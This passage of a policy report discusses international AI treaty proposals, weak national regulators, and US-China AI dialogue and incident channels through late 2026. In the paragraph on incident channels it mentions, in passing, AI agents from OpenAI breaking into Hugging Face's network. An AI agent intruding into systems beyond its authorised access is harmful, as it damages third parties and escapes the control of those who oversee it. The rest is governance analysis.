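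Belfield's agency would depend on national regulators until it began inspecting data centres, and Miotti's treaty would depend on them entirely until its members had created an agency. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would add a partial check by having institutes from several countries oversee the audits. Under MIRI's plan, a weak national regulator would matter much less for training runs, because American and Chinese inspectors would decide on those. It would matter more for the research ban, which each state would enforce through its own agency.

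Many states would fail an honest assessment simply because they haven't built the institutions yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public evidence from 24 countries. Most were fairly well organised on paper but weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. An IAIO that opened today would therefore have to set a low standard or accept very few members.

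### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

Any compute cap needs both the United States and China to take part, but so far the two governments have mainly agreed to hold talks. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side offered the other a way to verify compliance.

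On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*).

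An incident channel could be useful quite soon. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American network as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before anyone mistook it for an attack. Miotti's treaty includes a similar hotline, and MIRI's staged version of its agreement begins with confidence-building measures. But a hotline doesn't limit training or let inspectors into data centres, and a cap looks unlikely under the present American government. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported days later that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

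Researchers from the two sides have gone a little further than their governments. The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, published its report in November. The work was co-led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge, who had also helped write the IAIO proposal. The report calls for countries to coordinate their tests of AI models and to verify safety commitments in ways that others can check and compare. It presents its contributors' views and does not bind any government. Like the IAIO, it leaves out military AI.
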